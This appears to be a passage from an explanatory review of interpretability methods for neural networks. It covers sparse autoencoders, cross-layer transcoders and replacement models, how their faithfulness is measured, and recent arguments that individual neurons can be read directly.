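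The penalty also makes the features too weak. If the "cat" feature has strength $s$ for the cat's face, the loss is $25(1-s)^2 + 5\lambda s$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is lowest at $s = 0.9$, so the decoder returns (3.6, 2.7) instead of (4, 3). *TopK* autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features. Some features may never become active. To put them to use, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds a term to the loss that trains inactive features to rebuild what the active ones miss.

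### Where the descriptions come from

To describe a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what those inputs have in common.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had an unusual chance to check such descriptions because they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, adds small numbers. They could run every possible problem and see exactly when each feature was active. Several of their descriptions were wrong. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it was active only when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

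A feature can also be narrower than its description. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'" when examined individually. In other cases, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs, so the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

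*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by comparing trained autoencoders with partly random ones. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations, while one whose decoder directions stayed random explained 43%. Yet they scored 0.72 and 0.67 respectively at predicting a labelled property of a text from the single best feature. Features can therefore score well on such a test while describing the network poorly. On CLIP, the image and caption model, some trained features showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many remained ambiguous at two of the four layers.

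### Putting the reconstruction back

To measure how much the substitution degrades the network's output, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, replace that layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, and run the remaining layers. For language models, they record how much the *prediction error* rises. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the error is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

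Papers often convert this rise into a share of "loss recovered", which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{rebuilt}}}{E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{removed}}$ is the error after setting all the layer's activations to zero. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and 0 means that it predicts no better than with zeroed activations.

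Suppose the error is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activations removed. The share recovered is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 0.95, but the typical probability the model gives the right token falls by a third, from 13.5% (an error of 2.0) to 9.1% (an error of 2.4).

The score looks high because removing the activations raises the error to 10, close to the 10.8 that comes from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. If removal had raised the error only to 4, the same reconstruction would have scored 80%.

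Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated this from general trends in how models improve with scale. In the same discussion, Leo Gao agreed that comparing with zeroed activations gives misleadingly large numbers, and Neel Nanda warned that converting the loss in performance into computing power is hard to do well.

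### High scores that hide large errors

The share of variance explained can mislead even more. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In most of them, a few enormous activations put nearly all the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds 999 of 1,000 units of variance, an autoencoder that rebuilds it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still explains 99.97% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

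The same direction distorts judgements about which features matter. An autoencoder can rebuild it by adding several features that each point partly along it and otherwise cancel out. Removing one of them upsets the cancellation and worsens the predictions, so that feature looks important. But another training run may split the direction into quite different features. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features picked at random.

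Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred from run to run, but only 44% to 68% of all features did. Many of the variables in such an explanation therefore still depend on the autoencoder's random starting point as well as on the network.

The *error term*, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activations that the features miss. For the picture with the cat and the tree, it is (−1.5, 1.875). Adding it to the reconstruction restores the original activations exactly, but it is only a list of unnamed activations. Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of the error term, so it is not just noise. The error term adds to the lost variation described earlier if the network uses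 the information in it. Only different features can reduce that variation.

### Replacing the network's calculations

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the activations at the next point. Language models alternate between two types of layer. *Attention* layers move information between tokens, while *MLP* layers, which contain the neurons discussed here, process each token separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers take as input.

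A *transcoder* imitates an MLP layer. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output, using a few active features in between. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

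Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ the features computed from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. As with the autoencoder, training balances the squared error of the predictions against a sparsity penalty.

Replacing every MLP layer in this way produces a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the match may be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. But the replacement model is still a poor substitute for the original on the predictions tested, which are the ones that need explaining.

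Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They copy the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and the factors that rescale its activations, then add each layer's error term. The resulting *local* replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly.

This exactness holds by construction, however bad the features are. If an MLP outputs 10 on some prompt and the features predict 6, the error term is 4. Suppressing an earlier feature might lower the real output to 5 and the predicted part to 3, but the local model still adds 4 and outputs 7 instead of 5.

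A more useful measure is how much of the calculation runs through features rather than error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how active features influence each other and the output. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model adds "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features for the word "Digital" activate others that promote the letter D in the right position, and the other two words have similar paths. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt through features. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%.

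These graphs are too big to read in full, so the software prunes them, which costs more completeness. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. (This score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features.)

Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the graphs can be trusted by switching off one feature and measuring the effect on another. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also altered the activations in the original and local models in the same way and compared the resulting changes one layer later. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

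The method fails on some prompts. If a model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. In one example, per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain through "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model does work in several steps.

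Other ways of dividing up a network may lose less faithfulness. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components and reports a better balance between sparsity and faithfulness than either kind of transcoder. Part of this advantage may come from training the weight components to match the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately.

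In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully decomposing models is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the cross-layer method. The main reason given is that safety work on current models has become more urgent.

### Measurements on image models

Sparse autoencoders did well in the SURF tests, but putting their reconstructions back into image models gives mixed results, depending on which part of the model researchers replace.

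*Line of Sight* (2025) tests a model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy fell only slightly when autoencoders rebuilt the activations for the image tokens, but dropped to near chance when they also rebuilt the activations for the text. This is likely because the autoencoders had learned mostly from picture captions, while the test used harder multiple-choice questions.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies the cross-layer method to CLIP's image network. Accuracy stayed almost the same, or rose slightly, when the transcoders replaced the MLP outputs for only the *class token*, which collects information from the whole picture. Replacing only these outputs makes the test easier, because the original network still processes all the image patches that the class token draws on.

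*DifFRACT* (2026) shows a trade-off between faithfulness and the number of active features in image generators. In FLUX.1[dev], transcoders for the image part of the model had a normalised squared error of 0.04 to 0.23, depending on the layer, with 137 to 584 active features per token. In SD3.5-medium, the error was only 0.013 to 0.062, but with 867 to 2,986 active features per token. Few people could read an explanation with thousands of variables per token, even if each had a clear name.

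### The case for reading neurons directly

All these costs arise because researchers replace the network's own variables. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this replacement is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata had helped establish the older view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that interpretation was wrong, because no later neuron reads the combination back out.

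Cammarata argues that faults in the design of Inception v1 made its later layers hard to interpret. He trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

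For language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function and about 7% had two related ones, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of functions seem to have developed step by step. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

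Cammarata warns against relying heavily on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers might disagree about whether these form a single topic.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero, prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which would take an error of 2.0 to about 2.06. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching a neuron off and substituting activations predicted from its description repaired 73% of the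 damage that the test could repair. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" to both answers (the tool is called John the Ripper). An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

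A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

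Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperform neurons at the same level of sparsity. Their test zeroed every activation below a threshold, including strongly negative ones. Tigges and colleagues found that strongly negative activations matter in Qwen, so the test may have underrated neurons if the tested model's activations could be negative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of variables as autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

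### How many neurons an explanation needs

Readable neurons don't make a short explanation if a prediction depends on too many of them. In a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models have to keep for each token if the prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for the smallest and largest models tested in four families:

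| Family | Model size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises because larger models have so many more neurons. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues had on the order of a hundred active features per token, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. A few hundred features are easier to follow, but replacing the activations with them changes many of the model's predictions. Neurons can preserve the predictions, but a reader then has tens or hundreds of thousands of them to follow. Explaining one specific behaviour may take far fewer, as in the grammar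 task.

The same reply questions whether Goodfire's model is typical. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks and through one that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the selected sub-networks and all of the neurons in the always-on one. Counting both, they kept about 18%.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the findings depend on which prompts researchers study. Interpretability is meant partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and researchers can learn little about it from averages over ordinary text. The scrambled malware request exposed this weakness in transcoders, and neuron descriptions would need a similar test.

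Neurons also cover only part of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that superposition is unlikely in the neurons of a well-trained model, but expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs much more compression. If so, reading the residual stream directly would still require finding directions in it, with a sparse autoencoder or some other method.

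Neurons can be useful in practice without describing the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons to detect harmful text and to change how models behave. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. As detectors, they generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
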